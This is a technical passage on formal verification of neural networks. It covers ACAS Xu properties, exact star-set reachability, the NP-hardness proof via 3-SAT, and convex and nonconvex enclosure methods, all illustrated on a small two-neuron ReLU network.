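The 2026 competition had 50 monotonicity problems on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. The right score for an advisory may well rise and then fall as an intruder's position changes, so these counterexamples aren't necessarily faults in the networks.

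Two different networks can be compared in the same way. Engineers often retrain a network or quantise it, meaning that they store its numbers with fewer digits to save memory. They may then want to prove that the new network g stays close to the old one:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every x in X

Such a proof can show that an earlier safety result also applies to a replacement network. The small network never outputs more than 2 and its limit is 2.5, so any replacement whose output stays within 0.5 of the original's on the whole square is also safe. Version 2.0 has the declaration "isomorphic to" for networks with the same layout but different weights. The competition's 50 problems of this kind used ACAS Xu networks, and the best tool proved 46 and found counterexamples to the other four.

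### Building the requirement into the network

Before version 2.0, engineers often got around the limits of the format by changing the network. The LinearizeNN benchmark asks whether an aircraft-taxiing network stays within a margin u of a simpler linear model, Ax + b. The safe range for the output therefore moves with the input, which the old format could not express. The proposers added a connection that carries the inputs to the end of the network, and a linear layer that combines them with the output. In effect, the solver checks

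−u ≤ f(x) − Ax − b ≤ u

which is a fixed interval again.

In the power-grid benchmark from the previous section, the network's predictions should be consistent with the physics of the grid and within the limits of its equipment. Checking this requires sines, cosines and squares, which the proposers wrote as extra layers so that the extended network outputs the amount by which a prediction breaks each constraint. An output is then safe if none of these amounts exceeds the tolerance. The best tool proved 62 of the 69 problems safe and found counterexamples to six. Version 2.0 has multiplication but no sine or cosine, so this benchmark would still need its extra layers.

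CAISAR, a platform that passes properties to various solvers, automates a similar step by merging several networks and parts of the specification into one new network. Roy and colleagues object that the merged network is not the one that will run in the product, and that merging prevents a solver from sharing bounds between copies. A mistake in an added layer also changes the property, and the solver cannot detect the change.

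### Whether the set captures the requirement

A solver can prove that outputs lie in S, but not that S is the right set. Property 2 of ACAS Xu required that COC never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. A solver found counterexamples on 35 networks. Engineers later decided that the requirement was wrong and the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, whatever it was.

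By contrast, the networks satisfy Property 3, but it guarantees very little. In its input set, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in under a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, count anything closer than 500 feet as a collision. By that measure, two aircraft at the same height would collide whatever turn the network advised. The property is still worth checking, because a network that advised "clear of conflict" here would be broken.

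Clavière and colleagues argue that this difficulty is general. Aviation standards expect engineers to break down a system's requirements into a complete specification for each component. For a neural network, the specification is usually a set of training examples, which gives the right answers only at those points. ACAS Xu must keep aircraft far enough apart over time, and no list of score inequalities is known to be equivalent to that requirement. Clavière and colleagues therefore check the aircraft and the networks together. Another option is to derive the safe set from a proof about how the aircraft moves.

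Other safe sets are also proxies for safety. The object detector passes if one box is right, even if other boxes show nonexistent obstacles that would make a car brake. In the benchmark with the drawn vehicle, the proof shows that the second network's estimate matches the requested distance, but that estimate could be wrong. The power-grid benchmark's tolerance was adjusted by testing how easily a simple attack could find a violation, which makes for interesting problems but doesn't show that a grid can withstand a violation of that size.

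Requirements about what a camera sees are even harder to write down. "Do not steer left when the road bends right" has a simple output condition, but nobody has a formula over pixels for a road that bends right. Cheng and colleagues instead used the detector described in the previous section, which takes its input from a late layer of Audi's network. This turns the requirement into a rule about outputs: if the detector's output indicates a right-hand bend, the suggested steering must not be far left.

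Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows a bend and the detector misses it, in which case the proof doesn't cover the image. Their guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaved safely on any training images the detector missed. This probability can be high even when the detector is poor. If 1% of images show a sharp right-hand bend and the detector misses half of them, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%, although the proof leaves out half of the sharp bends. The share of bends missed would be a more useful number.

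For some properties the detector hardly works. When Cheng and colleagues tried to detect vehicles in neighbouring lanes, their detector did little better than chance. They suggest that the network had discarded this information by its late layers because choosing the next point to steer towards didn't require it. A detector attached to an earlier layer might do better, but the solver would then have to analyse more of the network.

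## Computing the output set exactly

A ReLU network is affine on any part of the input set X where no neuron switches between active and inactive. A computer can therefore find the reachable set f(X) exactly by cutting X into such parts and applying the matching affine map to each. Each part yields a polytope, and f(X) is the union of these polytopes.

### Passing a star set through a layer

In 2019 Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the star sets described in the previous section from earlier work on linear control systems. A star set, or star, has the form

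{c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}

where c is the centre, the columns of V are the directions and α holds the coefficients. For a box of inputs, the simplest choice is c = 0 with the identity matrix as V. Then α is the input itself, and Cα ≤ d lists the limits of the box.

The affine part of a layer, which turns z into Wz + b, turns the star into

{(Wc + b) + (WV)α : Cα ≤ d}

An affine map changes the centre and the directions, which the computer updates by matrix multiplication, but leaves the inequalities on α unchanged. The 2017 method of Xiang and colleagues instead described each polytope by inequalities on the coordinates of its points. Applying an affine map then takes much more computation, because the computer may have to eliminate variables, which can create many new inequalities.

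Cutting a star with a half-space is also cheap. To keep only the points with h·z ≤ g, the algorithm substitutes c + Vα for z and gets one new inequality on α:

(h·V)α ≤ g − h·c

The algorithm then handles the ReLUs of the layer one neuron at a time. For neuron i, it finds the smallest and largest values of zᵢ over the star by solving two linear programmes. If zᵢ is never negative, the ReLU leaves the star unchanged. If zᵢ is never positive, the ReLU outputs 0, so the algorithm sets the i-th entry of c and the i-th row of V to zero, which flattens the star in that direction.

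If zᵢ can take both signs, the algorithm splits the star along zᵢ = 0. It leaves the half with zᵢ ≥ 0 unchanged and sets zᵢ to 0 in the other half. Both resulting sets are stars, and both go on to the next neuron.

Tran and colleagues calculate the ranges once, before the first cut in a layer. Later cuts can make these ranges out of date, so the algorithm may cut a piece that lies entirely on one side of the cut and produce an empty half. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) point out in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* that a star is empty exactly when no α satisfies its inequalities. The algorithm can check this with one more linear programme and discard the empty half.

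Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, proved that a ReLU layer turns a union of polytopes into another union of polytopes, so the exact output set has this form however many layers the network has. A single polytope often can't represent the whole set. For example, if x ranges over [−1, 1], the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) traces an L shape with one arm along each axis, which is not convex and so is not a single polytope.

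### The four regions of the small network

The small network from the first section computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square [−1, 1]². The first affine map gives z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both range from −2 to 2, so both neurons can switch. The first neuron cuts the square along one diagonal, and the second cuts both halves along the other diagonal. This leaves four triangles, which meet at the centre of the square:

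| Part of the square | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | (h₁, h₂) | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) | 2x₁ | [0, 2] |
| Top | ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | (x₁ + x₂, 0) | x₁ + x₂ | [0, 2] |
| Bottom | ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | (0, x₁ − x₂) | x₁ − x₂ | [0, 2] |
| Left | ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | {0} |

The union of the four ranges is [0, 2], so the network satisfies y ≤ 2.5 on the whole square.

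The stars avoid the looser enclosure [0, 4] because they express h₁ and h₂ in terms of the same x₁ and x₂. In the right-hand triangle, increasing x₂ raises one neuron's value by as much as it lowers the other's, so x₂ cancels out of the sum.

The method also finds the spike from the first section, which random tests nearly always miss. The three extra neurons cut the square along x₁ = 0.5, x₁ = 0.500001 and x₁ = 0.500002. Two of the resulting strips are only a millionth wide, but the algorithm handles them like any other piece because it works with inequalities instead of sample points. It finds outputs of up to about 4.5 there.

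### Finding every counterexample

When a network is unsafe, the exact method can return all the counterexamples instead of just one. From the first layer to the last, the algorithm only adds inequalities on the coefficients α, so the same values of α describe an input and its output. After intersecting an output star with the unsafe set, the algorithm can therefore apply the inequalities of the remaining piece to the original input star. This gives all the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs in that piece.

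Suppose the safe set for the small network is y ≤ 1.5. The unsafe outputs are those above 1.5, and the four pieces give:

- right: 2x₁ > 1.5, so x₁ > 0.75
- top: x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, a small triangle at the upper right corner of the square
- bottom: x₁ − x₂ > 1.5, a small triangle at the lower right corner
- left: none, because y = 0

Together these inputs cover 9/64 of the square, or about 14%. A tool that stops at the first counterexample might report only (1, 0), and an engineer couldn't tell from that point alone whether the failure is rare or affects a seventh of the inputs. The full set also shows where the failures are. If they are all in a part of X that cannot occur in practice, the engineer may need to correct X rather than the network.

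Tran and colleagues tried this on an ACAS Xu network. They made up a property that the network violates, which is that whenever the score for "strong right" is at most 15.09, the score for "clear of conflict" is below 15.8. The exact reachable set consisted of 421 stars, 60 of which overlapped the unsafe set. Once they had the reachable set, constructing the complete set of counterexamples took about one second. They suggest using such sets of counterexamples to retrain the network.

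### How many pieces there can be

Each neuron that can take both signs may double the number of pieces. According to Tran and colleagues, checking a network with N neurons means solving 2ᴺ linear feasibility problems in the worst case. Each problem is small, because it has only as many variables as the input star has coefficients (five for ACAS Xu), and each neuron adds at most one inequality.

Usually, most sign patterns cannot occur. With the spike, the small network has five neurons, so 32 patterns are conceivable, but only 13 occur. Some are impossible because x₁ can't be both above 0.500002 and below 0.5. On the ACAS Xu network above, 300 neurons produced only 421 stars.

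Part of the reason is geometric. Each neuron in the first layer cuts the input space along a flat boundary, and n flat cuts through a space of m dimensions produce at most

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 + … + (n choose m)

regions. An ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons in its first layer and five inputs, so this layer can create at most about 2.4 million regions, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, sign patterns. The 2017 method of Xiang and colleagues goes through all 2ⁿ patterns of a layer, including the impossible ones. The star algorithm works neuron by neuron and never reaches most of them.

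This limit disappears when a network has at least as many inputs as neurons in the first layer, because every sign pattern can then occur somewhere in the input space.

### Why the worst case is hard

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof of hardness encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT as a network. The puzzle gives a formula made of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. A fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

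Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an encoding that needs only one hidden layer and one output. Take the formula

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C)

and let the inputs a, b and c range over [0, 1], with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first clause fails only when all three variables are false. For inputs of 0 and 1, the neuron ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. The second clause fails only when A and C are true and B is false, and ReLU(a + c − b − 1) detects that case in the same way.

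Inputs between 0 and 1 don't correspond to true or false, so the network also needs a term that favours the two ends. The sum ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(½ − a) equals |a − ½|, which reaches its maximum of ½ only at a = 0 and a = 1. The whole network is

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + c − b − 1)

where each absolute value stands for two ReLUs. The output never exceeds 1.5. It equals 1.5 only when every input is 0 or 1 and no clause fails. For example, (0, 1, 0) gives 1.5, so making B true and the others false satisfies the formula. The input (0, 0, 0) breaks the first clause and gives 0.5, and (½, ½, ½) gives 0.

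If the safe set is y < 1.5, a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. The same construction turns any formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m hidden neurons. Verification is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT, even when the network is shallow, the input set is a box and the safe set is a half-space. Sälzer and Lange also proved hardness for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

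Katz and colleagues had used the same idea in 2017, but Sälzer and Lange found mistakes in their proof. Part of the original construction was meant to force each input x close to 0 or 1 by requiring that ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) be at most ε, but every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement when ε is at most ½.

The other mistake was in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but they didn't show that a counterexample with a manageable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange guess the sign pattern instead. Fixing the signs leaves a linear programme, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The repaired proof confirms the original result and shows that the difficulty comes from the sign patterns, since the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

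Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, as Bollig notes.

Some stronger lower bounds for verification assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the worst-case time for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Together with encodings like the one above, the hypothesis implied that verification takes exponential time in the number of neurons. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026, so those bounds no longer have any basis. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables, along with a version of the result in the proof-checking language Lean.

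The NP-completeness proof does not use the hypothesis, so it still stands. The new algorithms don't make verification faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Activations without straight pieces

The star algorithm works for any activation function made of straight pieces. Antal and colleagues extended it to unbounded input sets and to several functions besides ReLU. These include the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of replacing them with 0, and the hard tanh. The hard tanh is constant at both ends and rises in a straight line between them, so a single neuron can cut a star into three pieces.

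The sigmoid function, σ(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), and the similar function tanh are curved, so they generally turn a polytope into a set with curved boundaries. No finite union of polytopes equals such a set, which means the star algorithm can't compute it exactly. Nobody knows whether any other algorithm can decide every question about networks that use these functions.

The difficulty goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons, and the words of logic. It has been an open question since the 1950s whether this remains true when statements can also use the exponential function, and Bollig still described it as open in 2026.

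In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved that this question is equivalent to one about neural networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(z) + 1). One direction is straightforward, because a formula with exponentials can describe each of these functions. For example, v = σ(z) means the same as v(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ.

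For the other direction, they recovered the exponential function from the activations. For any r between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(r) − 2 tanh⁻¹(r) + NLReLU(r) = ln r

A property can express the inverse functions by fixing a neuron's output and leaving its input as the unknown. This gives logarithms, inverting a logarithm gives an exponential, and adding logarithms gives multiplication. An algorithm that decided every property of these networks would therefore also settle Tarski's question.

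The proof in this direction depends on NLReLU, which is much less common than the other three functions. It therefore doesn't rule out that networks with only sigmoids are easier. If the answer to Tarski's question is yes, reachability is decidable for those networks as well.

The open question matters less in practice than it may seem. Suppose the safe set is y ≤ 2.5 and a method computes ever tighter bounds on the largest output. If the true maximum is 2.4 or 2.6, the bounds will eventually show whether all outputs are safe. Only a maximum of exactly 2.5 could keep the method running forever. Isac and colleagues note that the problem becomes NP-complete if the answer may be wrong by a small tolerance ε, which puts sigmoid networks in the same complexity class as ReLU networks.

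### The 2019 experiments

Tran and colleagues compared their exact algorithm with Reluplex and with another exact method that stored its pieces as ordinary polyhedra instead of stars. They used 17 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, and the network was safe in every case. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Properties 3 and 4, from the first section, cover an intruder directly ahead, which is approaching in property 3 and flying away more slowly in property 4.

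The star and polyhedron methods each used 90 processor cores on a rented cloud machine, while Reluplex could use only one. The polyhedron method had a limit of one hour and Reluplex a limit of 24 hours. These four cases include the slowest and the fastest for the stars (times in seconds):

| Property | Network | Reluplex | Polyhedra | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N1,1 | 5,986 | over 3,600 | 1,481 |
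| 3 | N5,1 | 1,097 | over 3,600 | 18 |
| 4 | N2,8 | 653 | 1,153 | 31 |
| 4 | N2,9 | 61 | 233 | 6 |

Across all 17 cases, the star algorithm was between 4 and 62 times faster than Reluplex, and about 19 times faster on average. Most of this advantage came from the extra cores. When Tran and colleagues ran the algorithm on a single core for property 4 on network N2,8, it took 790 seconds, somewhat longer than Reluplex. Ten cores cut this to 80 seconds. With 90 cores, the algorithm was never 90 times faster than Reluplex, so it occupied more processor time in every case. An engineer with many properties to check could have used the same machine to run many copies of Reluplex in parallel.

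The comparison with polyhedra is a better measure of the value of stars, because both methods had the same number of cores. The polyhedron method ran out of time in seven of the 17 cases, and the star method was 36 to 80 times faster in the other ten. Computing the reachable set took about 95% of the star algorithm's time. An engineer can reuse that set to check other properties with the same input set, while Reluplex has to start again for each property.

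The exact algorithm did much worse on images. Tran and colleagues took a 784-pixel picture of a handwritten 1 and looked for the largest change to every pixel at which they could prove that the classifier's answer stayed the same. On a network with 140 neurons, the exact method found a limit of 0.0036. The best of three enclosure methods could prove only 0.0027, about a quarter less than the exact limit. On four larger networks, with 250 to 4,000 neurons, the exact method reached the one-hour time limit without finishing, while all three enclosure methods gave an answer.

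The times for ACAS Xu are now mainly of historical interest, because complete tools have since become much faster on these networks, largely by avoiding most of the cuts. In the 2019 experiments, a version of the star algorithm that encloses each undecided ReLU instead of cutting the star already proved 16 of the 17 cases safe on a single core, in less than 14 seconds each.

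## Enclosing the output set

The exact method slows down because it splits a set in two whenever a neuron's weighted sum z can take both signs. At such a neuron, an enclosure method instead replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a simple region that contains it, and so carries a single set through the whole network. The work no longer doubles with each such neuron, but the final set is usually larger than the reachable set.

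Enclosures differ mainly in how much information they keep about the relations between neurons. The small network from the first section is enough to show these differences. Its output y never exceeds 2, and we check whether each method can prove that y ≤ 2.5.

### Intervals

The simplest enclosure keeps only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. If c holds the centres of the intervals and r their radii, an affine layer turns them into

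c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)], which is exact for one neuron. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the small network, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ both range over [−2, 2], which gives the enclosure [0, 4] from the first section. An output of 4 would require h₁ and h₂ to both equal 2 at the same input, which the intervals allow, but h₁ = 2 only at (1, 1) and h₂ = 2 only at (1, −1).

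### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same input share its coefficient, so a zonotope passes through an affine layer without loss of precision.

For an undecided ReLU on [l, u], with l < 0 < u, the method uses a band between two parallel lines:

λz ≤ h ≤ λ(z − l), where λ = u/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the graph's corner at zero. A new coefficient e, also between −1 and 1, gives the position between the two lines.

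On [−2, 2] the slope λ is ½, and the rule becomes h = z/2 + ½ + e/2. Adding the two neurons gives

y = x₁ + 1 + e₁/2 + e₂/2

The input x₂ has cancelled, as it did in the exact calculation, and the output range is now [−1, 3]. The upper bound is better than the 4 obtained with intervals, but the lower bound is worse than the 0, because the band includes negative values that the ReLU never outputs. A tool that computes both ranges can keep the better bound at each end, which gives [0, 3].

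### The triangle relaxation

The band ignores two simple facts about a ReLU, namely that h is never negative and never less than z. The triangle relaxation includes them:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ λ(z − l)

These inequalities describe the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph on [l, u]. For l = −2 and u = 2, the region's area is 2, compared with 4 for the zonotope's band and 8 for the interval method's box.

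Bounding the output is now a linear programme over all the neurons together, which gives [0, 3] on the small network. The lower bound comes from h ≥ 0 and the upper bound from adding the two upper lines. The faster version of the star method from the previous section encloses undecided ReLUs with the same triangle.

### Linear bounds carried back to the input

Solving a linear programme for each neuron takes too long in a large network. Linear bound propagation avoids this by bounding each ReLU with one line above and one below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is h = αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN and DeepPoly are the best-known methods of this kind.

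Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the procedure as a walk backwards from the output. To find an upper bound on y:

1. Write y as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons.
2. Replace each neuron by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the affine map that produced the z values, which gives a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier.
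4. Repeat until only inputs remain, then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum largest.

For the small network this takes one round:

y = h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The lower bound depends on the slopes, since y ≥ α₁(x₁ + x₂) + α₂(x₁ − x₂). Setting both slopes to 1 gives y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. Setting both to ½ gives −1, the same as the zonotope, and setting both to 0 gives 0, the exact minimum. The method α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. The search cannot improve the upper bound of 3, because the upper line has no free slope.

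The procedure needs l and u for every neuron before it can draw any lines. It gets the tightest values by treating each neuron in turn as the output, so the work grows with the square of the number of layers. A single backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and graphics processors can run many passes at once.

### Where the excess comes from

None of these four methods proves y ≤ 2.5, and they fail for two different reasons. The intervals [0, 2] for h₁ and h₂ are exact, so the interval bound on y is too high by 2 only because it ignores the dependence between the neurons. The triangle relaxation keeps z₁ and z₂ as functions of the same inputs, and its bound is too high by 1 because it relaxes the ReLUs. At the input (1, 0), for example, z₁ and z₂ are both 1, but each triangle allows h to be as large as 1.5.

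The error from ignoring dependence between variables grows with depth. Suppose a network with inputs in [−1, 1] applies the map (x₁, x₂) → (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) twice, with no ReLUs in between. The result is (2x₁, 2x₂), so both outputs lie in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] after the first step and [−4, 4] after the second, which is twice the true width. Every further pair of steps doubles this ratio, so after 20 steps the intervals are 1,024 times too wide. Control engineers call this the wrapping effect.

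Zonotopes and linear bounds are exact on affine layers, so they avoid this error, but their bounds can still loosen from layer to layer. A loose bound in an early layer widens the ranges [l, u] in the next, which leaves more ReLUs undecided and makes the region around each one larger. This loosens the following layer's bounds in turn. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) shows how fast this can happen by feeding a network's output zonotope back in as the next input, which is like stacking copies of the network. With three layers per copy, the enclosures stayed moderate for 33 steps, but with eight layers, their median size passed a million after 11 steps.

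The size of the input set similarly affects how tight the bounds are. In the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.2), neither neuron of the small network switches, so the zonotope, the triangle and the linear bounds are all exact. At radius 0.2, z₂ ranges over [−0.1, 0.7], and the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 1.45, while the true maximum is 1.4. On the full square, the bound exceeds the true maximum by 1. For a neuron with input range [l, u], the triangle's greatest height above the ReLU is −lu/(u − l). This gap halves when l and u both halve, and disappears when the range no longer includes zero.

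### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

The triangle is the tightest convex region around a single ReLU, so no method that encloses each ReLU separately, as a function of its own z, can give tighter bounds than a linear programme with a triangle at every neuron. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that nearly all the fast methods of the time fell into this class, including several that worked with the problem's mathematical dual and looked quite different.

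They then measured how much room was left below the limit. This required solving linear programmes for every neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained to classify handwritten digits using images altered to fool it (adversarial training). They were interested in the robust error, the share of test images that the network can be made to misclassify by changing each pixel by at most 0.1.

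An attack succeeded on 15.86% of the images. An exact solver with an hour per image placed the robust error between 16.25% and 34.37%. The best possible triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 61.59%, and a set of linear bounds that took much less computation gave 71.34%. So for at least 27% of the images, the exact solver proved the network safe but the triangle relaxation could not. Better slopes or faster solvers would not have helped with those images.

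### Bounding a neuron by its inputs

Several methods get past the limit, and the one that changes the least still treats one neuron at a time. The triangle relaxation bounds h using only the sum z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets a tighter bound by using the separate inputs that make up z.

The small network shows why. Since x₁ is at most 1, the first neuron satisfies h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂. Similarly, h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which is exact. No line in z₁ alone can express the first inequality, because z₁ = 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the inequality's upper bound on h₁ is 1 at the first input and 2 at the second. A neuron with many inputs has very many such inequalities, so a practical method has to search for the useful ones.

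### Constraints over several neurons

Another way is to bound groups of neurons jointly. In the small network, the single constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 is enough to complete the check. Finding it requires the true set of pairs (z₁, z₂), which is a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The surrounding box [−2, 2]² also includes the pair (2, 2), so if a method starts from the box, even the best joint convex bound is no tighter than the two separate triangles. Salman and colleagues proved that the same is true of any layer that applies its activations to each neuron separately, when the inputs to those activations range over a box.

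Generating joint constraints for every neuron takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore generate them for only a few neurons, chosen by the rules that verifiers already use to pick the most helpful case splits. On digit classifiers, their version of the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems than the standard version and took 17% less time. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) instead saves computation by tightening the bounds on individual neurons with linear constraints that the verifier has already produced.

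Joint constraints have a limit of their own, which Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) established in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. In their example, two hidden neurons produce pairs (u₁, u₂) that fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two arms that run along the axes as far as (2, 0) and (0, 2). Later layers compute

|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

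which is at least 1 everywhere on this shape. But any convex set that contains the tips of both arms also contains the point halfway between them, (1, 1), where the value is 0. A method that encloses each layer in a convex set therefore can't prove even that the output is at least 0.5, however many neurons it considers together.

Mao and colleagues proved that such errors can be arbitrarily large, and that treating any fixed number of layers jointly does not remove them. A method can still compute exact bounds if it first rewrites the network with extra neurons that leave its function unchanged, or splits the input set into convex pieces. Extra neurons don't help single-neuron triangles, which also need the input set split into more pieces.

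### Semidefinite relaxations

Three conditions describe a ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0

The last constraint contains products of variables, which a linear programme can't handle. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix M, and requires v·Mv ≥ 0 for every vector v, which is true of any matrix of actual products. This keeps some information about how pairs of neurons across the whole network vary together.

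On the small network the relaxation gives y ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which proves the property. The number has a geometric explanation. The network's output equals

y = x₁ + (|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|)/2

and the second term is at most 1 when x₁ and x₂ are numbers in [−1, 1]. The relaxation in effect lets them be vectors of length at most 1. If the two vectors are at right angles, the second term reaches √2.

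A doubly non-negative relaxation also requires products of non-negative quantities, such as h₁h₂, to be non-negative. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, illustrate the gain with the same two neurons as the small network. On a test network with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, their method matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. Most of the networks they tested had random weights and at most a few dozen neurons, and they leave open whether the relaxation stays this tight for large trained networks.

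The main obstacle is the computation needed to solve the semidefinite programme. A standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues use a faster solver, but it may stop at a local optimum, which is not a valid bound. A separate calculation must certify that the optimum is global, and in their experiments that calculation was itself a semidefinite programme as large as the original.

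According to Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, full semidefinite relaxations remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, while linear bound propagation scales to millions. Their method combines the two, using semidefinite reasoning only to tighten the linear bounds for each layer. It helps most when the input set is a Euclidean ball. Enclosing such a ball in a box, as α-CROWN does at each layer, multiplies its radius by √n in n dimensions, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. On five image classifiers, the method raised the share of images proved safe by between 17% and 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

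### Sets that are not convex

No convex enclosure works for the arms in the example by Mao and colleagues, so some methods use nonconvex sets, which can bend or consist of separate pieces.

A polynomial zonotope multiplies its fixed directions by products and powers of the coefficients, such as α₁² or α₁α₂. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) divides the coefficients into shared ones, which carry the dependence between coordinates, and independent ones, which absorb errors. With a curved set available, a parabola can replace the zonotope's straight band. On [−2, 2],

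ReLU(z) = z²/4 + z/2 + 1/8, with an error of at most 1/8

whereas the band's error is ½. Adding the two neurons of the small network gives

y = x₁ + x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 + 1/4, with an error of at most 1/4

so y lies in [−0.5, 2.5]. This proves y ≤ 2.5 with nothing to spare. In a deep network the degree of the polynomials would rise at every layer, so a tool has to simplify them as it goes, and each simplification adds error.

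A hybrid zonotope has some coefficients that can only be −1 or 1, along with linear equations that link the coefficients. A two-valued coefficient can select the flat or the sloping part of a ReLU, so the set represents the ReLU exactly. For the small network, two of these coefficients are enough to give the exact range [0, 2]. Finding the largest output is still hard, because in the worst case the tool must consider every combination of the two-valued coefficients.

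Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, cap the number of these coefficients. They rank the undecided ReLUs by the area of their triangles, keep those with the largest triangles exact and relax the rest. Keeping only some ReLUs exact doesn't always tighten the bound. If only the first neuron of the small network stays exact, the bound is still 3, because at the input (1, 1), h₁ is 2 and the second neuron's triangle allows h₂ = 1.

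### Tightness and time on ACAS Xu

Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, compared several of these methods on the ACAS Xu networks, using the input set of property 1. Their own method is a semidefinite relaxation that adds joint constraints on groups of ten neurons and tightens the bounds layer by layer. These are the average widths of the enclosure for the "clear of conflict" score:

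| Method | Average width | Relative to the tightest | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 5,241.5 | 56 | 0.16 s per network |
| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 s per network |
| Star sets with relaxed ReLUs | 332.0 | 3.6 | 5.9 s per network |
| Semidefinite | 93.1 | 1 | about 258 s per bound |

Each network has five outputs with two bounds each. To compute all ten bounds, the semidefinite method needs more than 40 minutes, excluding the time for tightening the layers, while α-CROWN needs three seconds. The ratios understate how far each method's enclosure exceeds the true reachable set, because they compare it with the tightest enclosure.

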